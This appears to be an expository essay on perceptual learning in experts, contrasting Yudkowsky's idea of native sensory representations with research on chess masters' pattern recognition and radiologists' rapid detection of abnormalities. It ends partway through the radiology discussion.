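# Expert perceptual learning and the limits of acquired representations in humans

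## What a native representation is, and why expertise tests the idea

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement, through experience, in how a perceiver extracts information. A wine taster learns to taste differences that a newcomer misses, and a radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray that the patient would overlook. Psychologists have studied such changes since the nineteenth century, but they still disagree about whether experience changes perception itself or the knowledge a person brings to it. Chess is a convenient place to start because the same information is available to everyone who looks at the board.

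Suppose a beginner and a master study the same middle-game chess position. The beginner works it out piece by piece, noticing that a bishop attacks a knight and that a pawn defends it, so if the bishop takes the knight, the pawn can take the bishop. A few steps later, the beginner has forgotten where the calculation started. The master sees an exposed king and a couple of moves worth thinking about. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist and chess player Adriaan de Groot (1978) counted an average of 38 legal moves per position in 40 positions from between the 21st and 25th moves of published games. He judged that only three or four moves out of thirty or forty usually deserve serious consideration. In one of his own tournament games, about 40 per cent of the positions offered no more than one good move.

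The two players have the same board but different representations of it. A representation is the form in which a mind or machine encodes information, and it determines what the mind or machine can read off directly and what it must work out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) gives an example from arithmetic. A computer chip adds two 32-bit numbers by combining their binary digits under a few simple rules. If engineers who knew nothing about digits built a machine that treated every number as an indivisible token, they would have to store the answer to every possible sum, which comes to 2³² × 2³², or about eighteen billion billion entries. Both machines would give the same answers, but addition is easier for the chip because it encodes numbers as digits.

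A native representation is an encoding that makes a domain's important features available directly and in parallel, without step-by-step reasoning. Human vision provides one for space. If two runners are on a straight road from A to B and one overtakes the other, anyone who pictures the road can see which runner is now closer to B. A program that held only sentences about roads and runners would need a separate rule for this case and for each of endlessly many others. The difference matters because step-by-step reasoning has to keep its intermediate results in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Those results soon crowd each other out, as they did for the beginner with the bishop.

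### Yudkowsky's account of the senses

The word "native" in this sense comes from Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His theory divides a mind into five layers, from bottom to top: neural circuitry (program code in a machine), sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation, meaning reasoning through a problem.

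A sensory modality is a sense such as sight together with the brain areas that process it. It processes information in stages, from lower to higher. In vision, the retina turns raw light intensities into local contrasts, the primary visual cortex extracts information about motion, orientation, colour and depth, and later areas recognise objects and work out where they are. Concepts form a level above these stages. A person is born without a concept of a butterfly, but forms one from experiences of butterflies that vision has already organised. Thoughts combine concepts, and instructions then pass back down to the modality, so somebody who has never seen a triangular light bulb can picture one immediately.

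This theory relies heavily on the distinction between modality and concept. When a chess pawn is tilted slightly, its image on the retina changes, but it still looks like the same pawn at a new angle. Yudkowsky attributes this to the modality, which keeps things constant while their images change, and attributes seeing two butterflies as members of one kind to the concept. He illustrates the modality's role with colour vision, borrowing from the psychologist Roger Shepard. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies along roughly five to seven dimensions, too many for an eye with three types of colour receptor to distinguish every surface. Natural daylight varies along only three, so three channels are just enough to cancel out the lighting and make a surface look the same colour at noon and at sunset. On this reading, evolution shaped colour vision to recognise the same thing again, at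 the expense of detecting some real differences between surfaces.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, a message to a mailing list, had already proposed building a modality of this kind for program code. A person reading a tic-tac-toe program recalls what each line does and reasons from there that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track, starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do, and so misses bugs. An AI with a "codic cortex" would take in all the code together, along with its higher-level features, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice a missing check for a null pointer (a reference that points to nothing) as readily as the eye notices an edge. He suggested that one way to build this was to run each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, and to treat the spread of results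 as a picture of what the line does.

Such a modality would only supply features to the thinking that writes programs and has goals. The 2002 chapter adds a test that a designer could apply. The two standard ways to compute the Fibonacci numbers, one recursive and one iterative, look quite different as code. Yudkowsky asks which features a modality must extract for both to appear as the same piece of code, as a pawn seen from two angles appears as the same pawn. He also warns against a modality that handles every conceivable program equally well. Human vision is useless on most possible patterns of pixels, and it is good at the ones found in the world because it is specialised for them.

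He thinks people have nothing like this for code. He compares the human programmer to a painter who has no visual cortex and must put down one pixel at a time. All of this was a design proposal, to be tested by building the AI, and he offered no experiments on programmers.

In the same message, Yudkowsky addressed whether Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who had lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue three years earlier, had a chess cortex: "Of course not. He has a visual cortex." Yudkowsky's view was that Kasparov had formed extremely powerful concepts about the chess representations inside that visual cortex. Deep Blue had no chess modality either. It extracted features from individual boards, not from the search tree as a whole, so it could not have recognized a pattern that recurred across the tree. It also played chess by itself, whereas a modality in Yudkowsky's sense works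 only as part of a larger mind.

Yudkowsky qualifies his answer about Kasparov a few lines later, where he writes that Kasparov "perceives and reasons about" deep regularities in the game and that the codic cortex should have the perceptions that human programmers have "consciously developed". So he grants that practice gives experts something very like perception, but he holds that what they learn belongs to the layer of concepts, and that the visual machinery underneath is still the general-purpose one that everybody has. In the later chapter, though, he allows that modalities wire themselves partly through exposure to the environment. He also cites the psychologist Susan Carey's suggestion, based on patients whose deficits occur together, that the brain system for recognising faces also serves for acquiring very fine visual expertise of other kinds. If she was right, that would mean part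 of the visual machinery exists to be trained.

### Perception that changes with practice

In 1890 William James described a person who had learned to taste the difference between the upper and lower halves of a bottle of a particular wine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* uses his example to explain what counts as perceptual learning. The change must last, come from experience, and be a change in how the wine tastes. A drinker who infers from some telltale sign which half is in the glass has learned something, but not a new way of tasting.

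The founding idea of the modern field comes from the American psychologists Eleanor and James Gibson. The subtitle of their paper *Perceptual learning* (1955) offers a choice between "differentiation" and "enrichment". On the enrichment view, the senses deliver a meagre signal, and experience adds memories and associations to it. The Gibsons chose differentiation, the view that the learner comes to extract information that was always in the light or sound but had gone unused. Eleanor Gibson pursued the idea for the rest of her career, studying infants, adults and a wide range of animals, and found differentiation in trades as different as sexing day-old chicks, reading sonar and landing aircraft. Kasparov, as Yudkowsky describes him, looks rather like a case of enrichment, with a great store of concepts added to a standard visual cortex.

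The definition that many later researchers work from is due to the psychologist Robert Goldstone (1998), in *Perceptual Learning*, who describes relatively long-lasting changes to an organism's perceptual system that improve its responses to its environment. He sorts the changes into four mechanisms:

- **Attention weighting:** the perceiver gives more attention to the features that matter for a task and less to the rest.
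- **Imprinting:** the perceiver develops detectors specialised for particular things it has met repeatedly.
- **Differentiation:** things that once looked or sounded identical come apart.
- **Unitization:** a single detection replaces a search for several separate parts.

Better performance after training doesn't prove that perception has changed, because people may only be using the same perceptions differently. Goldstone takes this objection seriously, and reports the psychologist Geoffrey Hall's argument that stronger and weaker associations explain many of the supposed cases more simply. The evidence that perception does change is mostly about when and where training has its effects. Practice at telling apart small movements in different directions alters the brain's electrical response over the primary visual cortex within a tenth of a second of the stimulus appearing. Some visual training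 helps only the trained eye, and only at the trained spot on the retina, which would be odd if the learner had picked up a general strategy. Some effects also persist when they do harm. For example, people who have practised searching for a certain letter keep noticing it after the experimenter tells them to ignore it.

These findings make it hard to argue that practice leaves early vision unchanged, but they concern stimuli such as tilted lines and small movements, which are far simpler than a chess position. An experiment by Thomas Palmeri, which Goldstone also describes, comes closer to the contrast between beginner and master. Volunteers judged how many dots were on a screen. Counting normally takes longer the more dots there are, but after several hours of training they took the same time for any number from six to eleven. They had stopped counting and could see the answer, as if they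 had a small native representation, but only for arrangements they had practised. The results fit better with memorising the number for each arrangement than with learning to see number at a glance.

Kellman and Massey (2013) make the boldest claims for trained perception in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise*. They argue that perception itself delivers abstract relations and that practice keeps retuning it to the task. They reject the view that perception is fixed and only supplies basic features to a separate faculty of thought. Their first example is chess. Deep Blue's successors examined upward of 200 million moves a second, while a human player is estimated to examine about sixteen in a whole turn, in four lines of play each about four moves deep. Kellman and Massey thought the best grandmaster could still beat the best program on a good day. That is no longer true, but the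 comparison still shows how little searching a strong human player needs. Something other than search must therefore account for most of a strong player's skill, and they say it is perceptual learning.

Kellman and Massey divide the gains from practice into discovering what matters and extracting it more fluently. Their account of expertise is close to the definition of a native representation given above. Novices process features one at a time, under a heavy load on attention, while experts take in larger units faster and do more of the work in parallel. "Much of thinking turns out to be seeing," Kellman and Massey write, "if seeing is properly understood." If seeing includes picking up abstract relations, some of what Yudkowsky calls conceptual becomes perceptual by definition, and part of the disagreement is only about where to draw the line. De Groot had the same difficulty. In a passage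 reprinted in the National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), he observed that experienced players immediately perceive things they once had to abstract or infer, and added that not much was known about how this happens or where the border between abstraction and perception lies.

### What the evidence has to settle

Studies of experts can help with the factual part of the disagreement, including the question of how far training builds new representations. Practice might only speed up the use of representations that everyone has, or store familiar cases in memory (the patterns that chess researchers call chunks). More ambitiously, it might produce something worth calling a new mental module, a specialised mechanism that runs fast and automatically whatever the person believes. Speed alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, as the dot counters show. Researchers also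 need evidence about how trained people handle new cases, and which kinds of structure they fail to see however long they train.

The other question is whether that failure matters for comparing people with machines. Call the bound on which representations a person can build by training the acquisition limit. It is separate from how fast or how long a person can think, but the two are easy to confuse because both kinds of advantage appear together in discussions of artificial minds. Yudkowsky's own list of the advantages such a mind might have includes new sensory modalities alongside faster serial processing and added hardware. He expected a modality for code to help so much that an AI might outdo human programmers before it matched people in general intelligence. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* objects that people already get better at programming by inventing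 ideas and languages, so that a few lines now do the work of a box of punched cards in the 1970s, and that nobody has shown that improving a mind from the top is less effective than rebuilding it from below. On this view, the hard part of programming is devising new concepts, and perceiving code better would help mainly with the bookkeeping. Whether that is right depends on how much of an expert's skill lies in perception, and on how much of that perception a person can acquire.

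## Chess: what masters see in a position

De Groot first looked for the source of chess skill in how far ahead players calculate. He had players think aloud while they chose a move, and compared how many moves they considered and how deep they looked. He found no large differences. World-class players examined about as many possibilities as strong amateurs but reached the good moves much sooner, while weaker players spent a lot of time on the consequences of bad ones. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the psychologist Gobet repeats de Groot's claim that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

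It is hard to measure what a player understands in five seconds, but easy to measure what the player remembers. De Groot showed players a position from a master game they didn't know, took it away after between two and fifteen seconds, and asked them to set it up again. According to Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, de Groot's grandmaster put back 93 per cent of the pieces correctly after two to five seconds. The weakest player in the study, who was about class A, barely managed half. (On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, class A runs from 1800 to 2000. Masters start at about 2200 and grandmasters at about 2500.)

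### The recall and copying experiments

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether a grandmaster might simply have an exceptional memory. They studied only three players: a master, a class A player and a beginner. They took ten middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces and ten endgames with 12 to 15, all from games between advanced players. They made eight more boards by scattering the pieces of real positions at random. In the recall task, a player looked at a board for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory, then got another five-second look if there were mistakes.

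After one look at a real middle game, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, all three players placed fewer pieces correctly than the beginner had on real positions, and the master, with about two, did slightly worse than the others. The master's advantage therefore depended on the pieces standing in arrangements that occur in games, rather than on a better memory in general.

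Sixteen pieces was still well short of the 23 or 24 that de Groot's masters typically got right. The master complained about positions that came from the middle of an exchange, because he couldn't get the "sense" of them. Chase and Simon therefore tried nine quieter positions from a book of chess puzzles, and his score rose to 81 per cent, against 49 for the class A player and 33 for the beginner. He recognised the actual game in four of the nine, always within a second, but scored only slightly higher on those (83 per cent) than on the rest (79 per cent). Remembering particular games therefore can't explain how well he did.

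Chase and Simon used the copying task to find out what units, called chunks in chess research, the players were using. Each player copied a position onto an empty board beside it and could glance at the original as often as he liked. Chase and Simon assumed that he took in one chunk per glance. Players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance, but typically took about three seconds when they glanced back at the position before placing the next piece. The recall task had no glances to count, so Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks.

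To check whether the two-second rule was arbitrary, Chase and Simon examined five relations between successively placed pieces: attack, defence, adjacency, same colour and same type. Two pawns in a chain, one guarding the other, share four of these. Pieces placed in quick succession shared several relations far more often than random pairs, whereas pieces placed on either side of a long pause shared relations little more often than expected by chance. The relations between pieces recalled in a quick run also closely matched those between pieces copied in a single glance, with a correlation of 0.89.

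Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were stock patterns, namely pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. His first chunk in a middle game averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled more chunks per middle game than the beginner (7.7 compared with 5.3), which doesn't fit the idea that everybody can hold the same number of chunks.

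### From a chunk to a move

Chase and Simon's explanation, chunking theory, has four steps:

1. The player looks at a group of pieces. A series of quick tests on its features (which piece is on this square, which on that one) leads to a matching pattern in long-term memory.
2. A label for the pattern goes into working memory, which in the original theory holds about seven. The details stay in long-term memory, and the label is enough to retrieve them.
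3. The pattern brings to mind a move or a plan that has gone with it before.
4. The player makes that move in imagination, looks at the resulting position in the same way, and recognises new patterns that suggest the next move.

In one type of position that arises from the French Defence, a common opening, Black has castled and has a king on g8, a rook on f8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has also castled and has a king on g1, a rook on f1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. In the centre, white pawns on d4 and e5 face black pawns on d5 and e6. White also has a queen on d1 and bishops on c1 and d3. A beginner has to remember eighteen separate pieces, while a master remembers three familiar groups (the two castled positions and the central pawns) plus White's queen and bishops.

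The master also notices that Black has no knight on f6 to guard the h7 pawn, because White's pawn on e5 has driven it away. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, say that in several French Defence positions that Black has mishandled, the bishop's capture of the h7 pawn is "self-evident" to masters. If the king takes the bishop, White's knight checks from g5. If the king then returns to g8, the queen threatens mate from h5. A beginner may never consider giving up a bishop for a pawn. But recognising the pattern doesn't prove that the sacrifice works, because the king can go to g6 instead of g8, and the master has to calculate what happens then.

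### Why Gobet and Simon added templates

Interruptions harm players' recall less than the theory predicts. If players kept only a few labels in working memory, they should lose them as soon as they had to think about something else. But in 1976 the psychologist Neil Charness filled a thirty-second delay with another task and found that recall dropped by only 6 to 8 per cent. Even looking for the best move in a different position lowered recall only slightly. Players can also look at several boards in a row and then rebuild four or five of them fairly well. Gobet reports that one player, after training in a mnemonic technique, managed nine boards and as many as 160 pieces.

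The chunks also seemed too small. Masters who describe a position usually name its opening or its main plan, and almost never mention clusters of three or four pieces. Larger chunks alone don't solve this, because any particular arrangement of fifteen pieces is rare, and a master would need to know an enormous number of them to recognise one in most games.

Gobet and Simon's solution was the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and slots that the player can fill with details of the current position. The core holds about a dozen pieces that hardly vary within a type of position. In the French example, the core might contain the central pawns and the two castled kings, and the slots might record where White's other knight stands and whether Black has moved the h-pawn. According to the theory, filling a slot takes less than a second, and the information survives an interruption because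 the template is in long-term memory. The template is also linked to plans and typical moves for that type of position.

Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated the 1973 experiment on a computer with 26 players. In the original, players could pick up several pieces at once, so the size of a hand may have limited the size of a chunk. In the new version, players placed each piece separately with a mouse. After subtracting the time it took to move the mouse, Gobet and Simon found the same two-second boundary and much the same relations between pieces. But the masters' largest chunks in recall averaged almost seventeen pieces, while the 1973 master's largest was typically five. Masters and class A players now differed by less than one in the number of chunks they recalled, so the awkward difference found in 1973 largely disappeared.

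In a few cases, a player's entire reconstruction counted as a single chunk. We would expect very large chunks if masters use templates, but they are weaker evidence for the slots, because a master can fill a slot or move on to another chunk quickly enough to leave no two-second pause.

### How many patterns, and where on the board

Many accounts of expertise estimate that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks, though nobody has counted them. In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program called MAPP that learned patterns of pieces and used them to rebuild positions. It recalled more than a class A player and less than a master. They extrapolated to the number of patterns the program would need to match the best players, and got a range of 10,000 to 100,000. The often-quoted 50,000 falls within this range and is roughly the number of words an educated person knows.

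The range is so wide partly because of how recall grows with knowledge. In CHREST, a later program, recall followed the formula

percentage correct = *a* + *b* × log(number of patterns).

On a curve like this, each equal gain in recall requires multiplying the number of patterns by the same factor. A small error in the recall score the program has to match therefore makes a large difference to the estimated number of patterns. Gobet himself later used 150,000 chunks to approximate a grandmaster in a program that chooses moves.

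The psychologist Dennis Holding thought masters might store as few as 2,500 patterns. He suggested that a master stores each pattern once and recognises it in either colour and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon tested this by reflecting positions. A top-to-bottom reflection swaps the two sides but leaves the castled kings on their usual wing. A left-to-right reflection moves them to the other wing, where kings stand in only about 8 per cent of games. In the French example, the black king would end up on b8 behind pawns on a7, b7 and c7, and White would sacrifice the bishop on a7. Every attack and defence is still there, and neither side's chances have changed. If masters stored only the relations between pieces, they should recall all the versions equally well.

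Twenty-five players took part, and the results were as follows:

| Players | Original or top-to-bottom reflection | Any left-to-right reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% of pieces correct | 62.9% |
| Experts (rated 2000–2200) | 49.7% | 38.6% |
| Class A | 34.5% | 27.5% |

Reflecting positions left to right, which moved the kings to the unusual wing, reduced recall, but swapping the two sides made no reliable difference. Human players' recall fell by 10.3 percentage points after the left-to-right reflection, and recall by a version of CHREST that stored every pattern with its exact squares fell by 11.4. The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found a similar effect when he rearranged quarters of the board. Players recalled a board assembled from quarters of four different games about as well as a real position if each quarter was in its proper corner. When he swapped two quarters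 of one board diagonally, they remembered the displaced quarters even worse than random boards.

This result makes it hard to believe that masters store only abstract relations. They don't rely only on location either, since they still recalled 63 per cent of the pieces on boards reflected left to right, and Gobet and Simon accept that players may store patterns in both ways. They also acknowledge a flaw in the experiment, which is that reflection changes the direction of each pattern as well as its place. A player who remembered a pattern's direction but not its squares would therefore also recall less. The experiment removes one reason for lowering the estimate of 50,000 chunks, but it doesn't provide a new count.

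The perception of chess that masters build through practice only partly meets Yudkowsky's test for a sensory modality, which is that it should recognise the same thing from a new angle. A master takes in an attack on g8 more easily than the same attack mirrored onto b8.

### Perception or memory

Recall tests alone can't show that masters perceive a position differently. A player looks at the position for five seconds and may then spend up to a minute rebuilding it, so a high score could come from sensible guessing. De Groot pointed out that a person could get more than 44 per cent right just by setting up the average position from master games.

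Very short exposures give players less time to use strategies while looking. Gobet describes a 1973 experiment in which players saw a quarter of a board with eight white pieces for 150 milliseconds, too short a time to look around. Class A players remembered 6.7 of the eight pieces and weaker players 4.5. In another experiment, masters placed about 70 per cent of the pieces in a full position after seeing it for one second.

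In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (2001), Reingold, Charness and colleagues measured perception more directly by tracking players' eyes. Players looked at a board that flickered between two versions and had to find the difference. The computer showed the pieces clearly only in a window around the point where the player was looking. By varying the window's size, the researchers could work out how much of the board a player used at each glance. Experts took in a much larger area than weaker players on real positions, but not on random ones. This rules out the idea that experts simply have better eyesight or wider attention.

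Reingold and colleagues used a second task that required almost no memory. Players saw a three-by-three board with a king and one or two pieces that might be attacking it, and had to say whether the king was in check. Experts tended to look between the pieces instead of at each one in turn, as if they could take in several at once.

Another version of this task tested whether players examine possible attackers one at a time. If there are two, a player who does this can stop as soon as one gives check, but has to examine both before answering "no". The extra piece should therefore slow down "no" answers more than "yes" answers, which happened with novices but not with experts. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2015) explains the next step, in which the researchers coloured one attacker red and told players to ignore the other. The hint should help players who examine the pieces one at a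 time, because they have one fewer to examine, but not players who take in both at once, who may have trouble ignoring the second piece. Experts did have this trouble. When the red piece wasn't giving check but the other one was, the "yes" suggested by the other piece interfered with the correct answer, "no". Kiesel, Kunde and colleagues (2009) cite this work as evidence that experts encode chess relations automatically and in parallel.

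This comes closer to a native representation than anything in the recall experiments, because the expert seems to see directly a relation that the novice has to work out. But check is a very simple relation and one of the most practised in the game, so these tasks don't show whether a master sees a weak pawn structure in the same way. The skill is also specific to chess, and even to familiar chess symbols. In the brain-imaging study *It Takes Two*, Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues found that experts were faster than novices at identifying pieces and their relations but not at identifying geometrical shapes. In *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, Reingold and Sheridan (2023) gave players the harder task of spotting a double check, in which two pieces attack the king at once. The experts' advantage depended on seeing the pieces in a familiar notation.

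Some evidence also comes from ordinary play. In *The perceptual aspect of skilled performance in chess*, Charness, Reingold and colleagues asked experts and intermediate players to find the best move in five full positions. The experts were faster and more often right, and they made fewer fixations and moved their eyes farther between them. Their fixations lasted about as long as the intermediate players', so the experts weren't simply doing the same thing faster.

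### The case for search

Holding doubted that patterns had much to do with chess skill. In his SEEK theory (search, evaluation and knowledge), masters win because they search more and better, judge the positions at the end of a line more accurately, and know more about the game. He thought this knowledge was mostly general, and much of it verbal.

Dennis Holding's strongest evidence against explaining chess skill as pattern recognition was an experiment he published with Robert Reynolds in 1982. They gave players of different strengths semi-random positions. The stronger players remembered these no better than the weaker ones did, but they still found better moves. Pattern recognition doesn't easily explain this, because the positions contained so few patterns.

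Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that a player who looks ahead recognises patterns in each position along the way, as well as in the starting position. Memory for the starting position is therefore the wrong measure. This is consistent with what Chase and Simon wrote in 1973. It also makes the theory harder to test, because an experimenter would need to know what a player recognises three moves into an imagined line.

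Gobet and Simon concede two of Holding's other points, that players store positions in long-term memory faster than the original theory allowed and that the original chunks were too small. Templates were meant to fix both problems. They reject his emphasis on words, because tasks that occupy a player's visual and spatial imagination badly disrupt memory for positions, while tasks that only occupy speech have little effect. They also accept that stronger players look slightly further ahead on average, though they don't consider a wider range of moves. De Groot's finding needs a small correction, but the difference in depth looks too small to explain the gap between a master and an amateur.

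Another way to separate search from recognition is to reduce thinking time. In 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to count the blunders in grandmasters' games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco. The players averaged less than thirty seconds a move in rapid games and about the same in blindfold games, in which they couldn't see the position. They made 6.85 blunders per thousand moves in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games, compared with 5.02 in classical games between the same players, played at about three minutes a move. Chabris and Hearst concluded that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed.

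Gobet draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, a modest increase if their strength comes from search. But he admits nobody can say whether the increase is large without knowing how often weaker players blunder. A computer count of blunders also misses the small errors that decide many games between grandmasters. The figures show that grandmasters can play very well with little time, and that more time still helps them. Chabris and Hearst called the argument over whether recognition or search matters more "perhaps fruitless". Gobet thinks computer models can settle it, but both sides agree that strong players need both abilities.

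Recognition can interfere with search. Saariluoma found that players tend to choose a familiar mating pattern when a shorter but less common mate is available.

### Patterns or concepts

Holding's other claim, that masters rely on general knowledge more than specific patterns, has held up better than his attack on chunks. One test of it is how well masters recall random positions. Psychology textbooks long repeated Chase and Simon's 1973 result that masters lose their entire advantage when the pieces are scattered. Gobet and Simon (1996) collected thirteen experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* and found that the strongest group remembered more than the weakest in twelve of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's. The advantage is small, about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions. Most of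 the experiments had too few players to detect it on their own.

Chunking theory can explain why masters have a small advantage on random boards, because someone who knows many thousands of patterns will occasionally find one there by chance. CHREST also recalled slightly more of a random board as it learned more patterns from real games. General knowledge of strategy should not help on a random board, which has no strategy to find. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch had suggested that experts can quickly store each piece on a mental chessboard, but then masters should do very well on random boards, and they place only five or six pieces. Gobet uses these results to argue for templates over the rival theories. He helped invent templates, and he had to guess at some of his rivals' predictions because they hadn't specified their theories in detail, but the small size of the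 advantage does favour his side.

The best evidence that concepts help players remember positions comes from a 2017 study of 79 players by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* illustrates their argument with the "bad bishop", which is stuck behind pawns on squares of its own colour. Two positions with a bad bishop may share no arrangement of pieces, so a program that only stores arrangements would miss the resemblance. Lane and Chang gave their players a memory task, a test on openings and strategy, and questions about how much chess they had played. Players who knew more about chess remembered positions better, even after Lane and Chang controlled for experience.

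This is a problem for a theory that contains only patterns of pieces, but less so for templates, which also contain plans and concepts. Gobet and Simon had already written that masters surely have some general ideas such as the fork, where one piece attacks two others. The study also can't fully separate concepts from patterns. Players who do well on questions about openings have probably studied more opening positions than others who have played for as many hours, and those are the positions that should become templates. To separate the two, an experimenter could teach some players the concept and show others only the positions.

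### Beginners

Nearly all this research compares masters with much weaker players, so we can learn little from it about when pattern recognition starts to matter. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports on a study of 51 Mexican university students with between six months and two years of basic chess training. Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues showed them twenty real positions and twenty random ones for five seconds each, and had them rebuild each position on an electronic board. The students also took tests of visual working memory, planning, mental flexibility and the ability to rotate shapes mentally.

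Even these beginners remembered real positions better than random ones, as Chase and Simon's beginner had. Their recall of real positions was also the best predictor of how well they played, explaining 35 per cent of the variation in their estimated ratings. Students with better visual working memory tended to have higher ratings, but this link wasn't significant once the researchers controlled for the other measures. Planning and flexibility didn't predict playing strength.

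The ratings came from a test with ten chess puzzles, not from tournament games. Puzzles reward players who spot familiar patterns, which may partly explain why the two scores correlated. The researchers suggest that beginners should practise recognising patterns from the start. But their study didn't train anyone, so the students' better memory for positions may have been a result of their chess skill rather than a cause of it.

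## Radiology: what experts detect at a glance

Researchers can test trained perception more directly in radiologists than in chess players. In most chess experiments, players rebuild a position, so memory and sensible guessing affect their scores. A researcher can show a radiologist an X-ray for a fraction of a second, ask whether anything is wrong with the patient, and check the answer against a biopsy or a later scan. Radiologists often report that some images look bad as soon as they appear, before they have found anything in particular, and these experiments test whether that impression is more accurate than chance.

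Psychologists call this first, overall impression the gist of an image. Viewers get it within a fraction of a second, before they search the image's parts. Everybody gets the gist of ordinary scenes. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) report in *Finding cancer in mammograms* that people need only about 20 milliseconds to tell a coast from a city. Radiologists seem to do something similar with images that mean nothing to most people.

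### From first impression to search

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who began studying in the 1970s how radiologists look at X-rays, proposed that reading an image has two stages. The radiologist first takes in the whole image and registers where it departs from normal anatomy, then inspects the suspicious places one at a time. *A time slice analysis of dentistry students’ visual search strategies* breaks the search down further. The reader picks out areas that need attention with short glances, examines each one with longer looks, and finally returns to any still in doubt.

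Medical students learn to inspect the anatomy in a fixed order so that they don't leave anything out. *Influence of radiology expertise on the perception of nonmedical images* cites early research showing that this has little to do with how experts read a chest X-ray. The method may not help students much either. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes an experiment in which students who had learned a systematic method looked at more of each image but were no better at interpreting it.

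Two kinds of evidence support the two-stage account. In 1975 Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too short a time to search, and they detected abnormalities with about 70 per cent accuracy. Kundel and other colleagues later tracked experts' eyes as they read mammograms (breast X-rays). The experts looked directly at 67 per cent of the cancers within the first second.

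### Measuring a glimpse

A score of 70 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how the reader judged the healthy patients. Somebody who calls every X-ray abnormal will catch every abnormality. Researchers therefore use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It compares the hit rate, the share of abnormal images that the reader calls abnormal, with the false-alarm rate, the share of normal images that the reader calls abnormal:

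d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. The numbers in this table are invented, and each imaginary reader has seen 100 abnormal and 100 normal images.

| Invented reader | Abnormal images called abnormal | Normal images called abnormal | d′ |
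|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Suspicious | 84 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Guessing | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Slightly better than guessing | 54 | 46 | 0.2 |

The cautious reader and the suspicious reader are equally good at telling the images apart, though they would send very different numbers of patients for further tests. On the scale for this ability, *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* puts Kundel and Nodine's 1975 result at about 1.

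### Mammograms in half a second

In 2013 the psychologists Karla Evans and Jeremy Wolfe and their colleagues showed mammograms to radiologists and untrained people for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Only the radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones. But when they had to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast, they did no better than chance.

If the radiologists had happened to glimpse a tumour, they should have had some idea where it was. In *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), Evans, Haygood and colleagues investigated what else radiologists could be detecting. They tested 49 breast specialists, who read more than 7,000 cases a year on average. To make the task hard, the researchers left out calcifications, which can show up as bright white spots, and used only subtle masses and distortions of the tissue.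 Each image appeared for half a second, and the radiologist then rated how likely it was to be abnormal. The table gives d′ for distinguishing each kind of image from a normal one.

| What the radiologists saw | Number of radiologists | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Both breasts, one with a lesion | 14 | 1.14 |
| One breast, with a lesion | 15 | 1.16 |
| The opposite breast, with no lesion | 15 | 0.59 |
| A small patch containing the lesion | 11 | 1.47 |
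| A patch of the same breast away from the lesion | 11 | 0.33 |
| A patch of the opposite breast | 11 | 0.40 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 9 | 0.97 |
| Both breasts, coarse detail only | 9 | 0.26 |

As before, the radiologists couldn't say where the problem was. When they saw both breasts, 21 per cent of their clicks landed on the abnormal region, compared with 18 per cent expected from random clicking.

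One possible clue was a mismatch between the left and right breasts. When Evans and colleagues paired breasts from two different women, d′ fell to 0.66, so symmetry may help a little. But radiologists who saw a single breast did as well as those who saw a pair.

Another possible explanation was breast density. Women with dense breast tissue have a higher risk of cancer, so the radiologists might have been judging only density. Two other radiologists rated the density of the images, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the abnormality ratings. This makes density an unlikely explanation, though Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful experiment might find a link. In the test with the opposite breast, someone judging by density alone would have scored about as well as the radiologists.

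The results from small patches suggest that the information is spread through the tissue, though different parts of the same breast probably repeat much of it. Each patch covered about an eighth of a breast. If eight patches provided independent information, a radiologist who combined them would multiply d′ by the square root of eight, raising 0.33 or 0.40 to about 1. Evans and colleagues point out that this is enough to account for the scores on whole breasts. But the whole opposite breast is a fairer comparison because it also has no lesion, and there the radiologists' d′ was only 0.59.

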